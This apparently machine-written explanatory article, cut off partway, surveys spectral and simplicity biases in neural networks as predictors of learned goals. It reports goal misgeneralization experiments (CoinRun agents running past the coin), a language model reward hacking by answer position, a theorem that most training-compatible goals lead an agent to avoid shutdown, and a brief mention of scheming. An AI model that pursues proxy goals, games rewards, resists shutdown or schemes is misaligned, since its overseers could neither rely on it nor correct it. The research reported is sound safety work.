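# Spectral and simplicity biases of neural networks as predictors of the goals they learn

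## Goals that training cannot tell apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training searches for weights that make the function do well on a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights do equally well on the examples but give different outputs on other inputs. Whatever makes a learner favor one of these solutions over the others is its inductive bias. Researchers have studied two such biases closely. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, and simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find functions that are simple by some stated measure. Both biases concern functions, but people who work on AI safety also want to know whether they help predict a network's goals when more than one goal fits its training.

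Almost all such training uses gradient descent. A program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning applies the same procedure to behaviour. The network, called the "agent", chooses actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the updates make actions that led to more reward more likely. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training inputs. For a classifier trained on photographs of cows in mountain pastures, a photograph of a cow on a beach is out-of-distribution.

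The word "goal" can easily imply too much. In the behavioural sense, a network's goal is what its behaviour consistently brings about across situations, with no claim about inner experience. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the network performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stronger definition, which requires the network to select its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how far networks without an explicit planning component do this. The behavioural sense is the safer default because an experimenter can check it by observing what the network does.

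### The set of compatible goals

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the problem a precise form. Take an agent trained with the reward function $\theta^*$, and split the possible states of its world into those it visited in training, $S_{\text{train}}$, and those it did not, $S_{\text{ood}}$. The training-compatible goal set $G_T$ contains every reward function under which the trained agent's choices in the visited states are the best ones available:

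$$G_T = \{\theta : \text{for all } s \in S_{\text{train}}, \text{ the agent's action in } s \text{ has the highest expected reward under } \theta\}$$

Informally, a goal is training-compatible if pursuing it would produce the behaviour seen in training, whatever it implies elsewhere. The set $G_T$ of such goals includes the true reward if training has worked, but it also includes many other goals. The values that $\theta$ gives to unvisited states do not affect the rewards received in training, so permuting them in any way keeps $\theta$ in $G_T$.

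Shah and colleagues have a small worked example that needs no neural network at all. A program learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from two of her past choices. It scores each flight as $c \cdot \text{price} + s \cdot \text{stops} + n \cdot \text{night}$ and looks for weights that put Alice's choice on top. Both times Alice took a non-stop night flight. The first cost 7 units, and the alternatives, each with one stop, were a night flight at 4 and a day flight at 8. The second cost 8, against one-stop flights at 5 by night and 7 by day. Written out, the two choices require only that

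$$3c \ge s, \qquad n - c \ge s, \qquad n + c \ge s.$$

Alice's real weights for price, stops and night are $(-1, -5, -3)$, meaning she dislikes all three, stops most. These weights satisfy the conditions, but so do $(1, -5, 2)$, which would mean she likes expensive night flights. A strong enough aversion to stops explains all of Alice's choices, so the other two weights can take almost any value. A program that learns the second set of weights will match her past choices but book her the worst flight on a new list.

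Krakovna and Kramar assume, for simplicity, that training picks uniformly at random from the goals compatible with it. Under this and several other assumptions, they prove that when a new situation offers the agent a choice between shutting down and carrying on, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead it to carry on, where $n$ is the number of suitable states it could reach and keep returning to. They list the uniform draw among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed. It is the one that matters for inductive bias, because a biased learner is more likely to learn some compatible goals than others, and predicting its goal requires knowing something about those probabilities.

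### The coin and the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles. The level ends when the agent touches an obstacle, reaches the coin, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

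In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels, generated by a program. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. Sometimes they hit it by accident on the way. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents appeared to have learned to get to the end. An unintended goal that coincides with the intended one in training is called a proxy goal.

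Two replications suggest that the agent gets most of the moved coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moves right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They think the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Several of them worked for a company, Aligned AI, and were presenting its remedy for the problem, but this comparison does not depend on the remedy. Shah and colleagues ran a neater check in their own replication by making the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed.

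Koch and colleagues also placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels in separate runs, and the agents ignored it less often as the share rose. Accounts differ a little on how much 2% achieved. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi took the graph to show that how often agents ran past the coin fell to a third, while plain failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, became more common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes 2% as enough to prevent the problem. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by training agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. Those agents collected the coin wherever it was.

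The 2% figure is not a general threshold. Koch and colleagues tried nothing between zero and 2%, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, and very rare exceptions can fail to help. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and scale the total reward in a level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then training can end with the proxy agent. This shows only that the outcome is possible; Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the theorem. In their experiments with a mouse in three kinds of grid maze, standard training kept producing the proxy goal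 until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in two of the environments and about 1% in the third. The strength of the bias toward the proxy seems to vary a good deal from task to task.

There is also some doubt about what the original agents had learned. The network has two outputs, one that chooses the action and one that estimates future reward. Koch and colleagues examined both for the 2022 version of their work. The reward estimate was much higher near the wall at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the estimate had peaked just before it. "Move right" therefore fits better than "get to the end of the level". The coin, the wall and rightward movement always went together in training, and distinguishing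 each pair took a separate test, so any description of a learned goal depends on the tests devised so far.

These results date from 2021 and 2022 and come from small networks; one training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The same ambiguity occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was option A, and the model learned to choose by position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case that is harder to fix. An agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right, may learn to predict either correctness or what the human engineer would say. These predictions differ only where the engineer would be wrong, so a training set without such cases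 cannot distinguish them.

### A wrong goal or lost competence

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the feedback in training was correct. This differs from a badly designed reward, where the agent does what scores well but the scoring is wrong. It also differs from an ordinary breakdown, where the agent no longer acts competently.

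Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot often visited them in the correct order, so the agent could earn reward by following it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles, collected repeated penalties and scored far below random movement. The agent's observations included the penalties, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong.

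Koch and colleagues quantified the distinction in toy cases by asking whether a path through a grid was better explained by an agent pursuing some goal or by a "device" reacting to its surroundings according to a fixed table. They constructed paths to imitate each kind of failure. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading reliably to the target's former location, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in general which goals should count as candidates.

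Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. A better world model should make the system somewhat more competent, but if the reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Goals compatible with training can form a continuum, and an agent can end up in the middle of it rather than with one goal or the other. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In longer episodes, once the monsters were gone, these agents still went for shields more than they should have, but less than an agent that valued shields for their own sake would.

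### Where a bias can act

Shah and colleagues say that the concept of goal misgeneralization shows that training can yield either the intended goal or another one, but cannot be used to predict which a given network will learn. They add that inductive biases will typically make one much more likely, and that a better understanding of those biases could allow prediction. Koch and colleagues likewise thought that the outcome depends mostly on which proxies the network's biases favour, since complex environments are full of them.

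"Bias" can refer to effects before training, during it or at its end, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others. Before training, randomly drawn weights are far more likely to compute some functions than others. Write $P(f)$ for the probability that they compute the function $f$. If training only discarded the functions that fail to fit the data, the final network would be a draw from the rest in proportion to $P(f)$. But gradient descent also learns some things sooner than others, and spectral bias is a claim about this order. A CoinRun agent, for example, might learn "press right" long before it responds to anything coin-shaped. Many training procedures also include a pressure towards small weights, which continues to act after the network gets every training example right and may favour a different solution from the one learned first. Networks can change substantially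 this late in training, as in grokking, where test accuracy rises suddenly long after training accuracy has become perfect.

A network may not keep what it learns first. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a never-ending world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first, any improvement at chopping increased its reward. Once the agent chopped well, it usually felled every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to stop chopping when few trees remained. It changed because its own felling created new situations in which fast chopping and sustainable chopping differ, so the result is weaker evidence about training on a fixed dataset.

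There are roughly four views on which goal a network learns when several fit its training data. The first is that the network behaves in the smoothest way compatible with the data, so that elsewhere its behaviour varies as slowly as possible with the input. This view applies to goals an idea from research on spectral bias, which is mostly about functions. The second, stated by Armstrong and colleagues, is that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with the data. Koch and colleagues leaned towards this view when they suggested that agents in CoinRun learned "move right" because it is such a simple rule for choosing actions. The third is that salience and training history determine the goal. Brown and Young (2026) argue for this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, based on maze experiments. They hold that agents generalise by the features their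 networks pick up most readily, and that goals learned early can persist. The fourth view is sceptical, and those who hold it doubt that biases towards certain functions are evidence about goals. They include critics of the argument that training favours scheming (performing well in training as a means to gain power later for another goal).

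## Why networks learn low frequencies first

The idea that a network behaves as smoothly as its training data allow came from experiments on the order in which networks fit the parts of a function. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues observed spectral bias in such experiments and named it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019). Another group independently observed it, and *Frequency Principle* (2019) extended the finding from toy problems to real image data.

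The frequency of a function is how fast its output oscillates as its input changes. The function $\sin(2\pi \cdot 5z)$ completes five cycles as $z$ goes from 0 to 1, and $\sin(2\pi \cdot 50z)$ completes fifty. More complicated functions are sums of such waves, and a Fourier transform gives the amount of each frequency in a function.

The frequency of an image classifier is different from the frequencies in the images it classifies. An image of a clear sky is low-frequency because its brightness changes slowly from one pixel to the next, while an image of grass is high-frequency. Each image is a single input to the classifier, a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, and the classifier's frequency is how fast its output changes as that point moves. A classifier that detects grass by its fine texture can therefore be a low-frequency function, if its output rises gradually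 as the texture gets stronger. One that measures only average brightness would be high-frequency if it switched labels at every small step from dark to light.

### The sinusoid experiments

Rahaman and colleagues trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise (the ReLU activation function). They trained the network for 80,000 steps and used all 200 points at every step, so that random sampling could not affect the order of learning. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, and they averaged the results over ten runs with differently shifted waves.

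The network learned the lowest-frequency waves first and the highest-frequency waves last, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so fitting the highest-frequency wave would have removed a hundred times as much error. After training, the experimenters also perturbed all the weights in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the function deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts, which suggests that high frequencies depend on many weights jointly having precise values.

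A Fourier transform is impractical for images, since even MNIST's small handwritten digits have 784 pixels. Rahaman and colleagues therefore measured the bias indirectly. They trained a network to tell two classes of digits apart, but added to the correct answers a wave that depended on the length of the input vector. The network learned a low-frequency wave along with the digits and did worse on clean validation data. With a high-frequency wave, validation error first fell to nearly its usual level and rose only later, as the network began to fit the wave. Making the high-frequency wave stronger only slightly raised the lowest validation error reached during training.

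The preference for low frequencies can also hurt generalisation. *Frequency Principle* gives the example of parity, the function that indicates whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit flips the answer, so the function consists of high frequencies, and networks generalise poorly on it. Low frequencies dominate in most natural image datasets, which may be part of the reason networks do well on them.

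### Why the error shrinks at different speeds

The usual explanation looks at what one small training step does to the network's output. Let $f(x)$ be the output for an input $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the error, meaning the output minus the correct answer. With squared error, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_j r(x_j)\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j),$$

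where the sum runs over the training examples and $\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$ lists how much the output for $x_j$ would change with each weight. If the step is small, the output for any input $x$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_j K(x, x_j)\, r(x_j), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much correcting the output at $x'$ changes the output at $x$.

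In general $K$ changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. In a very wide network each weight has to move so little that $K$ stays almost constant, and then the rest is linear algebra, as Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) show in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*. On the training inputs, $K$ is a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error that multiplication by $K$ merely rescales, and the scaling factor for pattern $i$ is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. (For inputs that fill a continuous space, the patterns are functions, or eigenfunctions.) Any error is a sum of these patterns with some coefficients $c_i$, and each coefficient shrinks independently of the others:

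$$c_i(t) \approx c_i(0)\, e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. At $t = 5$, about 0.7% of the first remains to be learned ($e^{-5}$), compared with 95% of the second ($e^{-0.05}$). The second pattern reaches 0.7% only at $t = 500$. If training stops at $t = 50$, the network has learned the first pattern completely but still has 61% of the second left to learn.

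For ordinary networks, smooth patterns have the large eigenvalues because multiplying by $K$ is a kind of averaging, which mostly removes rapid oscillations. $K$ is large when two inputs are close together, so a correction at one input pushes the outputs for its neighbours in the same direction. These pushes add up when the neighbours have errors of the same sign, and mostly cancel when the errors alternate in sign from one input to the next.

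*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) made this precise for two-layer ReLU networks. It proves that if the network is wide enough and has enough examples, then after $T$ steps the error in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues is at most $2(1-\lambda)^T$ times the size of the target's component in those patterns, plus a small constant. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue among those patterns. The theorem assumes nothing about the target function. It also shows that learning the patterns with large eigenvalues takes fewer examples and a narrower network.

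When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, Cao and colleagues show that the patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, with the degree $k$ in place of the frequency. If the dimension $d$ of the sphere is much larger than $k$, the eigenvalue for an even degree $k$ is at least of order $1/d^{\,k-1}$. With $d = 100$, that is 1/100 for degree 2 and one in a million for degree 4, so if these bounds are close to the true values, the degree-4 part takes about ten thousand times as long to learn as the degree-2 part. In their experiments, a network with 4,096 hidden units learned components of degree 1, 2 and 4 in that order, even when the higher-degree components were larger or when the inputs were spread unevenly.

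In the theorem's setting, the odd degrees from 3 upwards have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the network never learns degree 3, although it does learn degree 4. This is specific to networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's weighted sum), but it shows that the eigenvalues determine the order of learning and that frequency is usually, but not always, a reliable guide to them.

### What later work changed

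Mathematicians first proved the bias for evenly distributed inputs and later for uneven ones, as *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) recounts. The assumption of a constant kernel has been harder to drop. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that their results hold only in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) still criticises the kernel analyses for describing a fixed kernel and giving little guidance on how to change a network of finite width. This limitation matters for predicting goals because a network that learns to recognise coins or walls has changed its internal features, and the constant-kernel theory does not cover such changes.

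*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias is towards the main directions of variation in the dataset, whatever their frequency. It uses a toy dataset whose features are waves with frequencies centred on $\mu$. When $\mu = 0$, the network learns low frequencies first, as usual, but for other values of $\mu$ it learns frequencies near $\mu$ before the low ones. The derivation is limited to very deep networks in a linearised regime. In that setting, networks usually learn low frequencies first because common datasets vary mainly at low frequencies.

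Researchers also disagree somewhat over what "first" means. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, finds cases in which high frequencies converge faster and calls the principle a tendency rather than a rule. However, Zhai compares the amount of error each component loses per unit of time, whereas the exponential law describes the proportion lost. If the slow pattern from the earlier example (eigenvalue 0.01) starts with an error of 1 and the fast one (eigenvalue 1) starts with 0.001, the slow pattern loses ten times as much error at first, even though both follow the law. At least some of the apparent violations could arise this way.

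### Activation functions and the shape of the data

Changing the activation function can remove the bias. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, analysed a one-layer network with $n$ units in which only the output weights learn. With ReLU, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows like $n^4$. With the "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, the ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows. A ReLU unit stays active for all inputs above its threshold, so the units overlap heavily, while each Hat unit is active only within a short interval.

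They then trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on $\sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$. The networks with ReLU and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, showed the bias, and the Hat network did not. But the Hat network also started with much larger random weights (standard deviation 0.8 against 0.1), so the activation function was not the only difference. Smooth activation functions seem to strengthen the bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports smoother predictions with tanh and with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and argues that the kinks in ReLU make it easier to represent functions that are not smooth. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes the broader preference for simple functions to design choices, mainly the activation function.

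Activation functions cannot be the whole cause, though. *FreIE* (2025) found the bias in linear time-series forecasting models, which have no activation functions. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) found that correlations between successive data points brought the bias back in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. These networks learn their own activation functions, and researchers had thought them largely free of the bias.

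Rahaman and colleagues also gave the clearest demonstration that the data matter. They placed the training inputs on a flower-shaped curve with $L$ petals in the plane. At position $z$ along the curve, the distance from the centre is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi L z)$. The network had to learn sine waves along the curve with frequencies from 20 to 200. On a plain circle ($L = 0$) the usual bias appeared, and it faded as they added petals. This is because a wave that oscillates quickly along the curve can be a very smooth function of the coordinates in the plane, which are the network's inputs. With 20 petals, for example, the wave $\sin(2\pi \cdot 20 z)$ equals twice the distance from the centre, minus two.

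So a function can be called smooth only with respect to particular inputs. A rule about coins and walls may be smooth as a function of positions in the level but jagged as a function of pixels, or the other way round. In the flower experiments, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both classified the points on a 20-petal curve almost perfectly, yet they disagreed on unseen inputs over large parts of the surrounding plane.

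### Image classifiers are not smooth everywhere

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) tested modern image classifiers for spectral bias. Their first method extends the MNIST experiment to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They made the training labels less certain by an amount that varied as a wave over the space of images, then checked how readily a network learned the wave. Networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted high frequencies more readily. Networks also learned a wave more easily when it ran along the directions of low image frequency that dominate natural photographs, so ease of learning depended on image frequency as well as the wave's own frequency.

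Their second method needs no altered labels. They took two test images, blended one into the other in 50 to 100 steps, and measured how fast the classifier's output changed along the way. On CIFAR-10 they used 200 pairs from each class and 200 from each of the 45 combinations of two classes. During training, the learned function became higher-frequency on paths between classes, as spectral bias predicts, but lower-frequency on paths within a class. The gap widened with nearly everything that improved accuracy: longer training, more data, better architectures and moderate data augmentation.

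On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the gap between the two kinds of path also grew during training, but in some architectures the frequency within classes rose too, though more slowly. ResNet50, a standard image network, had higher frequencies in classes whose members look very different from one another. A limitation of the results on both datasets is that the paths mostly cross regions where the network has never had data, because an equal blend of two photographs doesn't look like a natural image.

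Even so, these measurements are evidence that networks are not smooth everywhere. A good classifier is nearly flat inside a cluster of similar images and changes steeply between clusters, because its outputs must match the labels. If the same holds for agents, the low-frequency bias supports a fairly definite prediction about a new situation that resembles one familiar group of situations. It gives much less guidance about a situation that falls between two groups, where goals compatible with training are likely to lead to different behavior.

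### Value functions in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state, counting later rewards for less. Yang and colleagues show that even a simple world can have a complicated value function. In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. There are two actions, and for each one, the graph of the next state against the current state is a jagged line with ten kinks. Looking ahead many steps means applying these functions repeatedly, which adds more kinks each time, so the correct value function contains more high frequencies the further ahead the agent has to look.

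A four-layer network with 400 units per layer badly underfitted this function after 400 passes through the data. It did no better when Yang and colleagues trained it directly on the correct values, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. Tripling the number of layers did not help, but training the original network for 2,000 passes did. Replacing the first layer with sine waves of adjustable frequency ("Fourier features") also helped, giving a perfect fit in 400 passes. The original network could represent the function but needed more training to learn it. An agent that has trained too briefly may therefore have a value function that is too smooth, and the problem may be worse for rewards that depend on distant consequences.

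The training method can push the other way. In temporal-difference learning, the program adjusts its estimate for a state to match the reward it receives plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for a plain table with one entry per state. The error again splits into patterns, which now shrink like

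$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)t},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda_i$ is close to 1 for patterns that hardly change from one state to the next, and close to $-1$ for patterns that flip sign at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $t = 5$, 95% of a constant error remains and only 0.005% of an alternating one. The order is the reverse of spectral bias, although "smooth" here refers to successive states of the world and not to similar inputs.

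Both effects operate at once in a network. Lyle and colleagues measured how much an update for one state changed the estimates for others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, trained networks spread their updates less than freshly initialised ones and behaved more like lookup tables. On ProcGen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, networks that learned only values also spread their updates less than networks that learned which action to take, at least early in training. A fresh network trained to copy a finished agent's choices did clearly better than that agent on new levels in five games. The CoinRun agents had one output for actions and another for expected reward, so what holds for an agent's value estimates may not hold for its behaviour.

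Two groups used Fourier features to speed up reinforcement learning but explained the gain in opposite ways, one by high frequencies that fit details and the other by low frequencies that ignore noise. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the learned frequencies and found that both designs ended up with similarly high ones, wherever they started. Both learned faster than ReLU networks but performed worse when observations were noisy. Penalizing large weights partly restored that performance.

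### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, usually work with text, which has no values between one symbol and the next. Instead of frequency, researchers therefore often study sensitivity, which is how readily the output changes when one symbol of the input changes. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity and a constant function the lowest. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers lean more strongly towards low sensitivity than LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) includes a possible reason in its review of later work: sensitive functions correspond to sharp minima of the training error, where small changes to the weights greatly increase that error. Rahaman and colleagues had seen the same fragility in their experiments with sine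 waves.

This preference can lead a transformer to learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers trained on strings with randomly corrupted bits tended towards the function that scored best on the corrupted strings, even where it differed from the function that had produced the labels. The paper attributes this partly to transformers' bias towards simple functions. However, more pressure towards simplicity does not always make this failure worse. An explicit penalty on complexity brought most models much closer to the true function in one experiment, though it made little difference for a majority-vote function.

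*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) studies how a transformer that has finished training processes prompts in which each symbol depends only on the one before. It proves that as the prompt gets longer and passes through more layers, the model's internal representations settle into a low-frequency form. The proof assumes certain properties of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each symbol draws on the others, and leaves open whether training produces them.

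## What the low-frequency bias predicts on unseen inputs

The kernel results describe the order in which a network learns the parts of one function. Predicting a goal also requires knowing which function the network learns when several fit the training data perfectly, and what that function does on unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) proves that very wide networks also show the bias outside the training set, but only on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs.

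The best evidence on inputs unlike any in training comes from functions of bits. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on all bit strings except those with a chosen pattern. Networks that fit the training strings can still differ on the withheld ones, so their behavior there depends on their inductive bias. In many cases, a single rule predicts that behavior.

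### Degree in place of frequency

Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$. Every function of $d$ such bits then has exactly one expansion as a weighted sum of products of bits, the Fourier–Walsh expansion:

$$f(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} \hat f(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i.$$

The coefficient $\hat f(T)$ is the average of $f(x)\prod_{i\in T}x_i$ over all $2^d$ inputs. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, and the degree of a function is the largest degree among its products with non-zero coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$, which has degree 3.

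These products act like sine waves. A product of $k$ bits changes sign when any one of the $k$ bits flips, so high-degree products oscillate quickly from one input to its neighbours. Parity, the product of all the bits, is the standard example of a high-frequency function. For a function with values $\pm1$, the average number of bits whose flipping would change the output is $\sum_T |T|\,\hat f(T)^2$. For the majority vote this is $\tfrac34\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 3 = 1.5$. Low-degree functions therefore have low sensitivity, which researchers have also found in transformers.

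Abbe and colleagues compare functions by their degree profile, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. For example, the majority vote has the profile $(\tfrac14, 0, \tfrac34, 0)$. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller number at the first place where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest profile among all those that fit the training data exactly. It is unique because if two different functions tied for the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and would have a lower profile, since averaging unequal coefficients lowers the sum of their squares.

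Their simplest kind of example has a frozen bit. Suppose $x_1 = 1$ in every training example and the target is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$. These three functions all fit:

| Function | Degree 4 | Degree 3 | Degree 2 | Degree 1 | Degree 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2 + x_3x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The minimum-degree interpolator is $x_2 + x_3x_4$, so the rule predicts that the network learns this function and ignores $x_1$. When $x_1 = -1$, the target is $-(x_2+x_3x_4)$, the negative of the predicted function.

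### Models for which the rule is a theorem

Abbe and colleagues proved the rule for random features models. These have one hidden layer of $N$ units whose incoming weights keep their random starting values, so only the output weights $a_i$ learn. If these start at zero, gradient descent on squared error ends at the fitting solution with the smallest $\sum_i a_i^2$. When $N$ is very large, the smallest sum that produces a function $g$ is

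$$\sum_T \frac{\hat g(T)^2}{v_T},$$

where $v_T$ measures how strongly a typical random unit expresses the product $T$. For suitable activation functions $v_T$ shrinks like $1/d^{|T|}$, so each extra bit in a product makes it about $d$ times as expensive.

Suppose again that $x_1$ is frozen at 1, with $x_1x_2$ as the target. Every mixture $\alpha x_1x_2 + (1-\alpha)x_2$ fits the training data. If the penalty on a product's squared coefficient is exactly $d^{|T|}$, the mixture's total penalty is $\alpha^2d^2 + (1-\alpha)^2d$, which is lowest at $\alpha = 1/(d+1)$. With 15 bits, about 6% of the weight stays on the higher-degree product; with 100 bits, about 1% does. Abbe and colleagues call this remainder the leak. They prove that it vanishes as $d$ grows, provided that the target depends on a fixed number of bits. For inputs spread evenly over all bit strings, $v_T$ is also the product's kernel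 eigenvalue, so it sets how fast the model learns the product and helps determine how much of the product remains at the end.

The activation function also matters. ReLU units express products of three, five or seven bits unusually weakly, a pattern similar to that in the eigenvalues Cao and colleagues calculated. When $x_0$ was frozen and the target was $x_0x_1x_2 + x_0x_3x_4x_5$, a ReLU random features model replaced $x_0x_1x_2$ with $x_1x_2$, as the rule predicts, but split the other term equally between $x_0x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_3x_4x_5$. A model with the activation function $(1+z)^6$ followed the rule for both terms.

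The other theorems concern linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. The only possible simplification in these networks is to replace a frozen bit with a constant. Abbe and colleagues proved that this happens in networks whose layers rescale each input separately, and in fully connected networks with two layers, if the starting weights are small enough. The fully connected networks also need starting weights that are suitably balanced between the layers. With small starting weights, the constant in the last layer immediately receives a large gradient, while the gradients of the weights on the frozen bit are tiny. The constant therefore accounts for nearly all of the frozen bit's effect before those weights have grown. Little error remains to make them grow later, so the order of learning does determine the final function in this case.

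### What transformers learned

There is no such theorem for transformers, so Abbe and colleagues tested them on strings of 15 bits, with ten random seeds per task. In the parity task, the correct answer is $x_1x_2$, and training omits every string with $x_1 = x_2 = -1$. On the remaining strings, $x_1x_2$ equals $x_1+x_2-1$, which is the minimum-degree interpolator, and the transformers learned a function very close to it. On the withheld strings, the interpolator gives $-3$, although the correct answer is 1 and no training label was below $-1$. A low-frequency function can therefore be badly wrong outside the training data, because it extends a linear fit beyond them.

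In the cyclic task, the target is the sum of all products of three neighbouring bits around a circle of 15, and training omits strings whose first three bits are all $-1$. The minimum-degree interpolator replaces $x_1x_2x_3$ with an expression in single bits and pairs, and keeps the other fourteen products unchanged. It is therefore wrong by 8 on the omitted strings, which make up one eighth of all strings, so its mean squared error over all strings is 8. The transformers' mean squared error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

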